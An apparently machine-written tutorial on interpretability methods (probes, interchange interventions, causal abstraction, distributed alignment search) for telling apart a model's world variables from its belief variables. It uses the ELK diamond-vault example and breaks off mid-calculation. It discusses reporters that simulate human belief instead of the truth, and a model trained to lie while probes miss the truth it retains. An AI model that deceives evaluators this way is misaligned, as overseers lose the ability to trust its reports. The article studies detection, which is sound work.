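# Identifying a model's internal variable by the predictions it controls: the state of the world or what a person will report

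## Why reading a variable does not show what it is about

A neural network that predicts events involving people has to track both the facts and what those people believe. A *world variable* is a part of the network's internal state that carries its estimate of the facts, while a *belief variable* carries its estimate of what some person believes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks, can often find a part of the state that matches the facts. The match does not show which kind of variable they have found, because people are mostly right about what is in front of them, so their beliefs agree with the facts on most inputs. Researchers can learn more with a causal test, which overwrites that part with the value it takes on another input and records whether the network changes its predictions of physical consequences, its predictions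 of what a person will report, or both.

### The vault

The difference matters most where people cannot check the facts for themselves. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, imagines an automated vault that guards a diamond. One network, the predictor, takes in footage from the vault's camera and a proposed sequence of actions for the vault's machinery, and predicts the footage the camera will record if the vault carries out those actions. A search procedure then looks through many sequences and picks one whose predicted footage looks good to people.

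Some sequences look good on camera but end with the diamond gone, because a thief has left a fake on the pedestal or someone has fed the camera a false picture. A predictor that gets this footage right must represent the tampering in some form, since the tampering makes the footage look as it does. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting the network to report what it represents.

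The obvious approach is to add a second output, called the reporter, to the predictor. The reporter shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. Developers train it on simple scenarios that people have labeled and are sure about, and hope it will still answer correctly when people are no longer sure.

Christiano and colleagues describe two mechanisms that would do equally well in this training. For simplicity, they suppose that the predictor and the human labeller each reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables linked by probabilistic dependence, and that the two nets differ. The *direct translator* computes the labeller's variables from the predictor's. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while a person thinks in coarser categories, such as whether the diamond is in the vault,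 in a robber's bag, or out of the country. The direct translator finds the diamond among the points and picks the matching category. The *human simulator* uses only the predicted footage and the actions to work out what a person would conclude from them.

On the labelled scenarios both mechanisms give the same answers, so they have the same training loss. Labelling mistakes favour the human simulator, which reproduces them, while the direct translator is penalised for correct answers. Otherwise, their answers differ only when the camera image is misleading. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares two worlds with the same camera image, one where the diamond is safe and one where it has been stolen and the camera hacked. Asked whether the diamond is on the pedestal, the human simulator answers yes in both worlds, while the direct translator answers yes only in the first.

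*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turned this argument into theorems. Its example is a network that learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's labels. The network may learn to predict correctness or the engineer's verdict, and only code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice will show which one it learned. The paper calls any system whose answers match the evaluator's best guess an *evaluation simulator*. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training and their pattern is learnable, every system that performs optimally under all shifts of its environment is an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training procedure that does not favor one equally capable system over another may still produce an evaluation simulator.

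The second theorem shows only that this outcome is possible, so it is not evidence that real training usually goes this way. It also concerns only training that depends on behaviour alone. A developer who can look inside the network has more information, and the Alignment Research Center's contest report mentions one reason to expect the human simulator and the direct translator to differ there. The simulator depends on the predicted observations, while the translator depends on intermediate results that the network uses to compute those predictions.

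### What there is to read

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token position. It updates these lists in a series of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from other positions, then a small neural network processes the list at each position separately. Both steps add their result to the list, so information from early layers can remain until the end unless a later step cancels it. This running total is called the *residual stream*, and the analysis in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) made it a standard object of study. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

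The list at one layer and one position is the network's *state* there. It is a vector in a space with one dimension for each number in the list, typically hundreds or thousands. A quantity of interest is usually spread across many of these numbers as a weighted sum, which corresponds to a direction in the space, rather than stored in a single number. A few directions together span a *subspace*, as two directions span a plane. In the two language models examined in *Talking Heads*, earlier layers write information into subspaces of few dimensions and later layers read it from there. From here on, an internal variable is a subspace at a given layer and position, and its value on an input is the state's coordinates in that subspace.

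Researchers usually read such a variable with a *linear probe*. They collect states from many inputs, label each one (diamond present or diamond absent), and fit a weight for every number in the state so that the weighted sum is high for one label and low for the other. This doesn't change the network. If the probe then labels new inputs correctly, the information is *decodable* at that place. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, credits the probing work of 2016 to 2019 with a rich catalogue of information present in activations, and adds that researchers still need to be careful about what they conclude from its presence.

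### Two variables, one label

Suppose a state has only two coordinates. The first is +1 if the diamond is on the pedestal and −1 if not. The second is +1 if the guard at the monitor believes it is there and −1 if not. In ordinary scenes the guard is right, so the state is (+1, +1) or (−1, −1), and a probe that uses only the first coordinate gives the same score as one that uses only the second or one that averages the two. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera, the state becomes (−1, +1), and the three probes give −1, +1 and 0. Fitting procedures usually penalise large weights. Here that penalty selects the average, which has the smallest sum of squares of all the weightings that fit, so the fitted probe is perfect on ordinary scenes but corresponds to neither variable.

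Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, demonstrated the ambiguity in trained language models and named it *perfect aliasing*. In his game, the prompt states a secret bit, and the model is supposed to tell the bit to an ally and its opposite to a rival. On ally trials the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same label, so a "truth probe" fitted on those trials is identical to a "prescribed-answer probe". A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random trial with bit 1 above a random trial with bit 0, so 0.5 is guessing. Jayabahu tested a version of Gemma-2-9B that reinforcement learning had taught to answer falsely on every rival trial. On those trials, the ally-fitted probe scored 0.006, while a probe fitted on ally and rival trials together scored 1.000 on the same states. The true bit could therefore still be decoded from those states, although treating the ally-fitted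 probe as a truth probe would suggest that the model no longer represented it.

The comparison is imperfect because the second probe had about twice as many examples and, since the bit appears in the prompt, may be detecting a retained copy of the text. Ally-fitted probes also do not always follow the prescribed answer. In two other models, which had learned to give rivals one constant answer, these probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 as truth probes. A researcher therefore cannot tell from the fitting data alone which label a probe follows. Adding inputs on which the candidate labels differ helps only if someone can label those inputs, which is easy when the experimenter sets the bit but impossible in the vault scenarios that people cannot judge.

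Searching for a model's knowledge without labels does not solve this problem. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) studied such methods, including contrast-consistent search, which looks for a feature that assigns a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to one. They proved that for any yes-or-no feature of the questions, some probe meets this criterion perfectly. In one experiment, they introduced a character, Alice, as an expert whom everyone copies, and added a line to each film review giving her opinion, which was positive or negative at random. On the language model Chinchilla-70B, the methods recovered Alice's opinion and failed on the review's sentiment. A plot of the model's states showed the reviews grouped by both, but more prominently by Alice's opinion. This is a small-scale version of the vault problem. The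 researchers expected future methods of this kind to still have difficulty separating a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

### Information that nothing uses

Even a probe that picked out exactly one variable would not show whether the network uses it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained probes on a small image transformer that counts black shapes, and also copied the state at single positions from a run on one image into a run on another. In the last layers, a probe could recover the total count with over 90% accuracy from the positions showing a shape, yet copying those states from an image with a different count did not change the answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly, but copying the state of one shape from a two-shape image to the position of the same shape in a one-shape image changed the answer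 from one to two. The study used a single network, synthetic pictures and twenty image pairs, so it shows that a state can be easy to decode without affecting the answer, or the reverse, but gives little evidence of how often this happens.

The finding from the middle layers is also relevant to probes that fail. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a linear probe tests only whether a weighted sum can recover the information, so the information may still be there in another form when the probe fails.

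A larger model shows the same gap within a single probe. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model was told to answer factual questions wrongly. They split the model's internal state into thousands of learned directions, then ranked these by the probe's weight on them and separately by how strongly the model's True/False answer responds to them. The two rankings shared about 12% of their top entries. Removing directions high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for directions that only the probe weighted heavily and 1% for random ones. When the researchers ranked the directions on half the statements and tested on the other half, the contrast shrank to 12% against 8.5%, so the size of the difference is less certain than which group had the larger effect.

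### A single swap

The remedy is to change the variable and see what follows. An *interchange intervention* does this with values that the network itself has produced. Take as the *base input* a description of a quiet night: the diamond is on its pedestal and the guard is watching the monitor. Take as the *source input* the same night, except that a thief has carried off the diamond in full view of the camera. Run the source input through the network and store the coordinates that the state has in the candidate subspace, at one layer and position. Then run the base input, overwrite those coordinates with the stored ones at the same place, leave the rest of the state alone, and let the remaining layers finish. In symbols, if *h*ᵇ and *h*ˢ are the two states and *P* is the projection onto the subspace, the new state is

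*h*′ = *h*ᵇ + *P*(*h*ˢ − *h*ᵇ).

Nothing else differs from the untouched base run, so any change in the output comes from the swap.

In the two-coordinate example, the base state is (+1, +1) and the source state is (−1, −1), both from scenes in which the guard is right. Swapping only the first coordinate gives (−1, +1), meaning the diamond is gone and the guard doesn't know. Unlike a probe alone, the intervention produces a combination that doesn't occur in ordinary scenes, without anyone having to stage or label a deception.

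### Two questions and four results

The last step is to choose which predictions to watch. A *readout* is a question the researcher asks the model before and after the intervention, measuring the answer each time. A *physical readout* is a question about a consequence that no person's belief or action brings about, such as what a scale sealed inside the pedestal will register. A *report readout* is a question about what a particular person will say or believe, such as what the guard will answer when his supervisor telephones. "Will the alarm sound?" would be a poor physical readout if the guard is the one who presses the button, because intervening on a belief variable would then change that prediction too.

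*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes an AI system that would make a similar distinction by taking factual statements in one syntax and statements about what a person would say in another. The separate syntax makes the question unambiguous, but it does not by itself show which internal variable an existing network uses to answer. Identifying that variable requires combining the two readouts with a swap.

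With the base and source inputs above, the swap has four possible results.

| Scale prediction | Guard prediction | First interpretation | Another that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| changes | stays | a world variable | a variable about the scale alone |
| stays | changes | a belief variable | a variable for the picture on the monitor, or for the guard's words |
| changes | changes | a world variable from which the network also derives the guard's belief | a subspace that mixes a world variable with a belief variable |
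| stays | stays | a variable the network does not use | the wrong layer or position, or an intact copy elsewhere |

The mixture in the third row is easy to produce. In the two-coordinate example, the fitted probe selected the average direction. Swapping along that direction turns (+1, +1) into (−1, −1), which changes both predictions even though the direction is neither the world variable nor the belief variable.

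More data of the same kind will not remove these ambiguities, because the meaning of a result depends on what affects what in the scene. If the guard has a clear view of the pedestal, a missing diamond should change what he says. Swapping the world variable before the network computes his belief should then change both predictions, and it would be surprising if only the prediction about the scale changed. If he is looking at a recording from the day before, the same swap should change the prediction about the scale but not the one about his answer, and a change in both would count against the hypothesis. The researcher therefore has to write down beforehand which variables the network is supposed to compute, which of them depend on which, and whether the swap comes before or after each step.

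Such a list of variables and arrows is a *high-level causal model*. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) explain in *Causal Abstraction* why interpretability needs one. Researchers can inspect every weight and activation in a network, so in a sense they already have all the low-level causal facts, but they lack a criterion for when a simple algorithm in human terms describes those facts faithfully. The theory of causal abstraction supplies this criterion by comparing what happens in the algorithm and in the network under matching interventions.

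## Theory: what each causal model predicts when a variable is exchanged

To compare an algorithm with a neural network under matching interventions, researchers need to write the algorithm in a form that specifies what happens when one of its variables is overwritten. The usual form is a *structural causal model*. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu et al., 2022) defines it as a set of variables, the values each can take, the *parents* each depends on, and an equation that computes each variable from its parents. Variables without parents are the inputs, and variables that nothing depends on are the outputs. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a constant and leaves the other equations alone, so the change reaches only the variables downstream. A neural network also fits this definition, since its activations are variables and its weights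 determine the equations, so researchers can intervene on it in the same way.

### Two algorithms for one vault

Suppose a network reads a short text about the vault that states two facts. The vault state *S* is either diamond or empty. The camera feed *F* is either live or a loop of old footage that always shows the diamond. The guard knows only what he sees on the monitor, trusts it, and says what he believes. The two readouts are again the sealed scale, which registers 200 g with the diamond and 0 g without it, and the guard's report to his supervisor, which is "present" or "missing". There are four possible inputs, with these correct answers:

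| Vault | Feed | Scale | Guard's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| diamond | live | 200 g | present |
| empty | live | 0 g | missing |
| diamond | loop | 200 g | present |
| empty | loop | 0 g | present |

One algorithm that gives these answers, H1, reads *S* and *F* from the text and then computes a belief variable *B*:

- *B* = diamond if *S* = diamond or *F* = loop, and otherwise empty
- scale = 200 g if *S* = diamond, and otherwise 0 g
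- report = present if *B* = diamond, and otherwise missing

Here *S* is the world variable, and an arrow runs from it to *B*. The algorithm first computes what is in the vault, then uses the result to compute what the guard thinks.

A second algorithm, H2, has the same equations for the scale and the report but no arrow between *S* and *B*. It computes *S* from the sentence about the vault, and computes *B* separately from the sentences about the vault and the feed. If someone overwrites *S*, *B* keeps the value that the text gave it.

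Either could describe a trained network. Both answer all four inputs correctly, so their answers alone cannot show which one the network follows.

### Exchanging *S* and exchanging *B*

In the base input, the diamond is present and the camera feed is live. We exchange *S* with its value from a source input in which the vault is empty. Under both H1 and H2, the scale now reads 0 g. Under H1, *S* is also a parent of *B*, so the guard's belief is recomputed. Because the feed is live, he sees an empty pedestal and reports the diamond missing. Under H2, *B* comes from the text, which still describes a diamond in front of a working camera, so he reports the diamond present.

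If the base has a looped feed instead, H1 recomputes *B* after the exchange, but the report stays the same because the loop shows a diamond whatever the vault contains. The table gives the answers after each exchange. In every row the base vault holds the diamond, so both algorithms answered "200 g, present" before the exchange.

| Exchange | Feed in the base | H1 | H2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *S* becomes empty | live | 0 g, missing | 0 g, present |
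| *S* becomes empty | loop | 0 g, present | 0 g, present |
| *B* becomes empty | live | 200 g, missing | 200 g, missing |
| *B* becomes empty | loop | 200 g, missing | 200 g, missing |

Bases with an empty vault show the same pattern. So under H1, the change in both readouts in the first row is consistent with *S* being the world variable.

The first row, where *S* is exchanged into a live base, is also the only one in which H1 and H2 make different predictions. Exchanging *B* does not distinguish them on any base. H1 and H2 also predict the same results for every exchange into a looped base, so a researcher who used only looped bases could not tell them apart, even though looped scenes are the only ones in which the facts and the guard's belief can differ.

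Looped bases are also needed to distinguish H1's world variable from a direction that mixes *S* and *B*. Suppose the base has a diamond and a looped feed, and the source has an empty vault and a live feed. The guard still says "present" if we exchange only *S*, but says "missing" if we exchange a subspace that carries both *S* and *B*.

These predictions assume that the exchange happens after the network has computed *S* and before it has computed *B*. If the network follows H1 but the researcher exchanges *S* a few layers too late, *B* already has its value, so the report stays the same and the result looks like H2. If the researcher exchanges the state at the word "diamond" before the network has computed anything from it, the effect is close to editing the text. Under H2, this changes *S* and *B* together on a live base, so the result looks like H1. A result from a single layer is therefore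 weak evidence for either algorithm. Only H1 predicts a stage, after the network has read the words, at which one variable still controls both answers. However, exchanging a subspace that happens to include both variables can give the same result under H2.

### Matching the algorithm to a network

The parts of a network aren't labeled *S* or *B*, so the researcher also has to specify which part corresponds to each variable. This specification is called an *alignment*. *Causal Abstraction*, by Geiger and colleagues, defines an alignment as assigning each high-level variable its own group of low-level variables and a map from their values to values of the high-level variable. Low-level variables outside these groups correspond to nothing in the algorithm. For the vault, an alignment might assign *B* a subspace at one layer and position, with a map from its coordinates to "diamond" or "empty".

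An algorithm is a *constructive abstraction* of a network under an alignment if translation and intervention can happen in either order with the same result. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, illustrate this with a petition on which 99 people vote. The low-level model has a variable for each vote. The high-level model has the number of yes votes in each of three groups of 33, and whether the petition passes. Suppose someone fixes the votes of the first group so that 20 of them are yes. Adding up the groups and checking the outcome then gives the same answer as setting the first group's total to 20 in the high-level model. It makes no difference which 20 people voted yes. The high-level model loses that detail but still predicts the outcome correctly. In symbols, with *L* for the low-level model, *H* for the high-level one and *τ* for the translation, the condition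 is

*τ*(*L* after setting *I* to *i*, run on *x*) = *H* after setting *τ*(*I*) to *τ*(*i*), run on *τ*(*x*)

for every input *x* and every low-level intervention that has a translation.

Translating a network's values into the algorithm's is difficult because a subspace can take infinitely many values that no input produces, and the algorithm does not define what they would mean. Interchange interventions avoid this problem by using only values that come from real inputs. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) explains that the input and the high-level model together determine what such a value means. If the source has an empty vault and a live feed, H1 gives *B* = empty, so the stored coordinates of the subspace aligned with *B* must stand for "empty". Using only these values weakens the conclusion. Lorenz and Tull call the resulting relation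 *interchange abstraction* and show that it amounts to constructive abstraction restricted to states that real inputs produce.

This way of assigning meanings can fail before any exchange takes place. Geiger and colleagues point out that two inputs may produce the same coordinates while the algorithm gives the variable different values, in which case the algorithm is not an abstraction of the network under that alignment. For example, a subspace that holds exactly *S* has the same coordinates for an empty vault whether the feed is live or looped, but H1 gives *B* = empty for the live feed and *B* = diamond for the looped one, so the subspace can't be *B*. Real networks seldom produce exactly equal coordinates on two inputs, so researchers usually have to run the exchanges to find out whether an alignment fails.

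When an exchange gives the wrong answer, the alignment may be wrong even if the algorithm is right. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, built a tiny network that answers true only if both of its inputs are 1. It rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees, adds the two resulting neurons and compares the sum with 1.8. Suppose the base is (0, 1), the source is (1, 1), and the researcher exchanges the first neuron. If that neuron stood for the first input, the network would now combine 1 with 1 and answer true. Instead, the neurons add up to 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so it answers false. If the researcher first rotates the coordinates back by 20 degrees, the first input can be exchanged by itself. The sum is then 1.88 and the network answers true, as the algorithm predicts. Because individual neurons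 can be the wrong axes, most work on larger networks learns the axes from data.

### Counting the matches

Trained networks rarely satisfy an all-or-nothing condition on every exchange, so researchers count how often it holds. *Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of exchanges after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. For one high-level variable and *n* possible inputs,

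IIA = (1/*n*²) × the number of ordered pairs (*b*, *s*) for which *N*(*b*, *s*) = *H*(*b*, *s*).

Here *H*(*b*, *s*) is the algorithm's answer on base *b* when the variable takes its value from source *s*, and *N*(*b*, *s*) is the network's answer on *b* when the aligned subspace takes its value from *s*. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, calls *H*(*b*, *s*) the *counterfactual label* and treats each match between the two answers as evidence for the hypothesis. In most networks there are too many pairs to run them all, so researchers sample them. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes IIA as a graded measure of how faithful an explanation is.

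A network can answer every input correctly and still differ from an algorithm when a variable is exchanged. Geiger and colleagues showed this in 2022 with another small network for the same both-inputs-true task. They compared it with an algorithm that stores the two inputs as separate variables and then combines them. Each variable has 16 ordered pairs of inputs, which makes 32 exchanges in total. The network's answer differed from the algorithm's on six of them, for an IIA of 81.25%. In one of the six, the base is (false, true) and the first variable comes from (true, false). The algorithm combines true with true and answers true, but the network adds 0.45 and 0.5, which is below its threshold of 1, and answers false. After one training step on an exchange of this kind, the IIA rose to 100%, and the network's ordinary answers stayed the same.

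IIA can also distinguish between algorithms that solve a task equally well, as we need to do to choose between H1 and H2. Geiger and colleagues (2023) trained networks to take two pairs of objects and answer "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The networks made no errors. An algorithm that works out whether each pair matches, then compares the two results, reached an IIA of 1.00. An algorithm that stores only the identity of the first object and leaves everything else to the last step never exceeded 0.55, where guessing would give about 0.5.

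### Scoring a false claim

A high score can still support the wrong label. Suppose a network follows H1, and a researcher has found the subspace that holds *S* but believes it holds *B*. If it did hold *B*, the guard's report after each exchange should match the report for the source input, and the scale should stay as it was in the base.

If the researcher uses only live scenes, there are two inputs and four ordered pairs. The guard's belief always equals the vault state in these scenes, so exchanging *S* has the same effect on his report as exchanging *B*. The false claim therefore predicts the report correctly in all four pairs.

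The four inputs form 16 ordered pairs of base and source, and the claim predicts the report correctly in 12. Two of the four errors occur when a live base receives *S* from the empty vault with the looped feed. The guard in that source would say "present", so the claim predicts "present", but the network combines an empty vault with a live feed and outputs "missing". The other two occur when a looped base receives *S* from the empty vault with the live feed. The claim predicts "missing", but the network outputs "present" because the base's feed is still looped.

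All four errors pair a live scene with a looped one. A careful experimenter might well choose a base and a source that differ only in the vault state, so that each exchange tests a single fact. Every pair would then have the same feed on both sides, and the false claim would again get a perfect score on the report, even though half the scenes were looped. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes a diagnostic that can reveal this pattern. The diagnostic links two inputs if the exchange gives the predicted answer in both directions, then looks for groups of linked inputs. For this claim, it links the two live scenes to each other and the two looped scenes to each other. The only link between the two groups joins the scenes that contain a diamond.

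The error shows up in the physical readout even without looped scenes. The claim predicts that the scale will not change, but the network's answer follows the vault state in the source. The claim is therefore right only in the 8 of 16 pairs whose vault states already matched. It is right in two of the four live pairs.

The next table compares this claim with three others about the same subspace. In each case, the network follows H1 and the exchanged variable is *S*. The numbers are counts of correct predictions.

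| Claim about the subspace | Report, 4 live pairs | Report, all 16 pairs | Scale, all 16 pairs | Both answers, all 16 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *S* in H1 (true) | 4 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| *S* in H2 | 2 | 12 | 16 | 12 |
| *B* | 4 | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| nothing uses it | 2 | 12 | 8 | 8 |

All three false claims score 12 out of 16 on the report. The claim that the exchange does nothing scores as well as the claim that the subspace is *B*, because in most pairs the guard says "present" both before and after, so the 75% is not partial support for *B*. When the test requires both answers to be right, the claim that the subspace is *B* does worse than the claim of no effect. An IIA figure therefore means little without the score that a claim of no effect would get on the same pairs. In four of the 16 pairs, the base and the source are the same input, and Geiger and colleagues note in *Causal Abstraction*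 that IIA on such pairs is just ordinary accuracy.

The score also depends on how often each kind of scene comes up. Suppose a fraction *q* of scenes have a looped feed, half of all vaults are empty whatever the feed, and the researcher draws bases and sources independently. The false claim errs on the report when a live base meets a looped source with an empty vault, which has probability (1 − *q*) × *q*/2. It also errs when a looped base meets a live source with an empty vault, which has the same probability. Its expected score on the report is therefore

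1 − *q*(1 − *q*).

This gives the 75% in the table when half the scenes are looped, 91% when one in ten is, and about 98% when one in fifty is. Text about real guards and cameras would probably contain few loops, so a natural sample of scenes would give the false claim a nearly perfect score. On the scale, the false claim's expected score is 50% for every value of *q*. The definition in *Causal Abstraction* makes the score's dependence on the sample explicit by including a probability distribution over interventions. Geiger and colleagues also mention a measure proposed by Beckers and others that uses the largest discrepancy instead of an average. A single failed pair would then count fully against the claim, provided the researcher had included it.

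### What a perfect score licenses

Suppose a network matches H1 on every exchange of *S* and of *B*, in all 16 pairs and on both readouts. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score for all variables shows that every possible intervention has the same effect in the algorithm and in the network. In practice, the interventions are limited to the exchanges that the chosen inputs allow. Within that range, the researcher may use the algorithm in place of the network, for instance to predict what the network will say about the guard after an exchange of *S*.

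The result does not settle what the variables represent. *B* could be the guard's belief or the picture on the monitor, *M*. The picture shows a diamond if the vault holds one or the feed is looped, which is also the equation for *B*. An algorithm with *M* in place of *B* therefore makes the same prediction for every exchange among these inputs, and both get the same score. To separate them, the researcher needs scenes in which the guard's belief differs from the picture, for example because he is asleep when the thief comes or a colleague telephones to tell him about the loop. The label "belief" is justified only to the extent that the inputs include such cases.

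A perfect score also doesn't show that the subspace holds only one variable. Geiger and colleagues (2023) studied BERT, a language model used to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". They found a subspace with an IIA of 100% for a yes-or-no variable recording whether the first word entails the second. A further search inside that subspace split it into a part for the identity of each word, with an IIA of up to 98%. The network had stored the identities of the two words, and later steps could work out the relation from them. In the networks trained on pairs of pairs, a similar search inside the variable for the first pair did not find the identity of the first object, so those networks do seem to have computed the relation itself.

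The same mistake is possible with the vault. Under H1, a subspace that holds both *S* and *F* would be mistaken for *B* if we looked only at the guard's report, because exchanging both facts makes him say what he would have said in the source in all 16 pairs. The scale reading exposes the mistake if it depends on this copy of *S*, because the weight then changes too. If the network keeps a separate copy of the two facts only for questions about the guard, the reading will not change. The researcher then has to search inside the subspace, as Geiger and colleagues did, and exchange the two facts separately.

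Testing *S* alone would also not show whether the network has a belief variable. Removing *B* from H1, so that *S* and *F* feed the report directly, does not change the predictions for exchanging *S*. *Causal Abstraction* calls this step *marginalization*, which drops a variable and connects its parents to the variables that depended on it. To claim that *B* exists, the researcher also has to locate and exchange it.

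A perfect score also doesn't rule out that another algorithm would have done as well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* notes that there is no systematic way to choose which algorithms to test. The score is informative only if the alignment is constrained, because a complicated enough map between internal states and variable values can make almost any algorithm fit.

### The order of inference

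H1 has an arrow from the vault to the guard's belief, matching the direction of causation in the world. A high-level model of a network need not follow that direction, because a network that reads text works from evidence and often has to infer causes from their effects. Lorenz and Tull make a related distinction between the low-level models in many sciences, which approximate how the world really works, and neural networks, which are computational models trained for tasks that may not be explicitly causal.

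Suppose some texts never describe the vault directly, but say, for example, "The guard, watching a live feed, writes in his log that the pedestal is empty." The network can easily work out what the guard believes, and has to infer the state of the vault from that belief. A looped feed makes the log useless as evidence about the vault, so texts with a looped feed also report what a locksmith found inside. An algorithm for these texts, H3, reads *B* from the log, then sets *S* equal to *B* if the feed is live and takes *S* from the locksmith's finding if it is looped. The causal arrow now runs from *B* to *S*, from belief to world.

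| Exchanged variable | On a live base | On a looped base |
|---|---|---|
| *S* in H1 | scale and report change | only the scale changes |
| *B* in H3 | scale and report change | only the report changes |
| *S* in H3 | only the scale changes | only the scale changes |

Exchanging *B* in H3 changes the predicted scale reading because the network uses its estimate of the guard's belief as evidence about the vault. If a guard with a clear view believes the pedestal is empty, his belief is good evidence that it is. The exchange alters the network's estimate of his belief, which can change the prediction even though changing the belief itself would not move the diamond.

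A researcher who assumed H1 and tested only live bases would therefore label H3's belief variable as H1's world variable. Looped bases distinguish the two because the guard's belief there carries no information about the vault, so exchanging it changes only his report. Live bases are still useful for separating H1 from H2.

The design of the texts can prevent some of this confusion. If every text explicitly describes the vault and the feed, the network does not have to infer the vault's state from the guard. Sentence order also matters because most language models read from left to right, so the state at one position can depend only on what came before it. If a text quotes the guard before describing the vault, the state at the quotation cannot contain a belief that the model inferred from that description. The researcher can also test the arrow in both directions, by exchanging the supposed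 world variable and checking whether the report changes, then exchanging the supposed belief variable and checking whether the scale reading changes.

### Physical events that run through belief

The choice of physical readout can also make the test fail. One such readout is the alarm that the guard sets off by pressing a button. Across the four inputs, the alarm is silent, sounding, silent and silent, while his report is "present", "missing", "present" and "present". The alarm sounds exactly when he reports "missing", so asking about the alarm is equivalent to asking about his report.

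With this readout, the belief variable can be mistaken for a world variable, since exchanging *B* changes both answers. Exchanging *S* on a looped base changes neither, so the network appears not to use the world variable. The false claim that *S* is *B* also appears to be confirmed a second time. If the claim includes the prediction that the alarm follows belief, it scores 12 out of 16 on the alarm, the same as on the report.

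In a causal model of the scene itself, therefore, no path may lead from a person's belief or action to the physical readout. The scale meets this requirement, and so does a light beam that the diamond blocks from reaching the far wall. A door that locks when the guard reacts does not meet it, and neither does the arrival of the police. Checking this requirement is separate from determining which causal paths the network uses. Under H3, the network predicts the scale's reading partly from the guard's belief, even though that belief does not affect the scale in the vault.

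A causal path that a question seems to exclude can return if the question is about a later time. The weight on the pedestal at the moment of the theft depends only on the diamond, but the weight the next morning may also depend on the guard, who might have noticed the theft, caught the thief and put the diamond back. A good question is therefore about the weight before anyone has had time to respond.

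The test also depends on nobody in the scene being able to read the scale. If its display hangs beside the monitor, the guard can learn of the theft even when the camera shows a loop. The scale would still be a sound physical readout, since his belief does not affect it, but its reading could now change what he believes. Exchanging *S* on a looped base could then properly change his report, and the looped scenes would no longer separate what is true from what he thinks.

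## Method: searching for the variable and scoring two readouts

To test H1 on a real network, a researcher has to find which subspace of a state with thousands of dimensions holds *S*. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses gradient descent to adjust a subspace until the network's answers after an exchange match the algorithm's. The result depends on which exchanges and answers the researcher uses, so most of this section is about choosing them.

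### Learning the subspace

The search has six steps.

1. Freeze the network, so that its weights stay the same throughout.
2. Choose a layer, a position and a number of dimensions *k*. Start from a random matrix *P* with one row for each number in the state and *k* columns. The columns have length 1 and are at right angles to each other (*P* is *orthonormal*).
3. Draw a base and a source input, and use the high-level causal model to work out the answer *y* that the exchange should give.
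4. Run both inputs, and replace the base state with *h*′ = *h*ᵇ + *PP*ᵀ(*h*ˢ − *h*ᵇ). Let the remaining layers finish.
5. Compute the loss, −log *p*(*y*), where *p*(*y*) is the probability that the network now gives to *y*. Adjust *P* to lower the loss, keeping its columns orthonormal, and repeat with new pairs.
6. Fix *P* and measure the interchange intervention accuracy on pairs that played no part in the search.

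The product *PP*ᵀ is the projection written as *P* in the earlier formula for a single swap. Multiplying by *P*ᵀ gives the *k* coordinates, and multiplying by *P* turns them back into a change to the state. Many matrices give the same product, so the individual columns of *P* have no meaning apart from the subspace they span.

A search of this kind can be small. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) used about 150 steps on roughly 160 to 240 examples. But eight columns for a state of 4,096 numbers contain 32,768 adjustable values, enough to fit chance patterns in a few hundred examples, so the last step needs new pairs. Geiger and colleagues measured the accuracies in their first DAS experiments on the training pairs, so those figures don't show how well the subspaces generalize.

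A failed search is weak evidence that the variable is missing, because gradient descent can get stuck in a local optimum. Geiger and colleagues ran each search from three random starting points and kept the best result.

The labels *y* usually come from running the causal model. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) takes them from the network instead. The researcher specifies the possible answers and how an exchange should change them, and the method measures which answer the frozen network gives on the source. In the vault example, the target for the scale is whatever the network predicts on the source input, so nobody has to know whether the diamond is really there. The researcher still has to say when the guard's report should stay the same, so they must know which scenes have a looped feed.

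### An exchange by hand

Suppose the state has only two numbers, and the layer is late enough that the network has already computed both *S* and *B*. Each is +1 for a diamond and −1 for an empty vault. The network stores *S* along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and *B* along (−0.8, 0.6). In a live scene with a diamond, both are +1, so the base state is

*h*ᵇ = (0.6, 0.8) + (−0.8, 0.6) = (−0.2, 1.4).

In a live scene with an empty vault, both are −1, and the source state is *h*ˢ = (0.2, −1.4). To exchange *S*, set *P* to the single column (0.6, 0.8):

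- *h*ˢ − *h*ᵇ = (0.4, −2.8)
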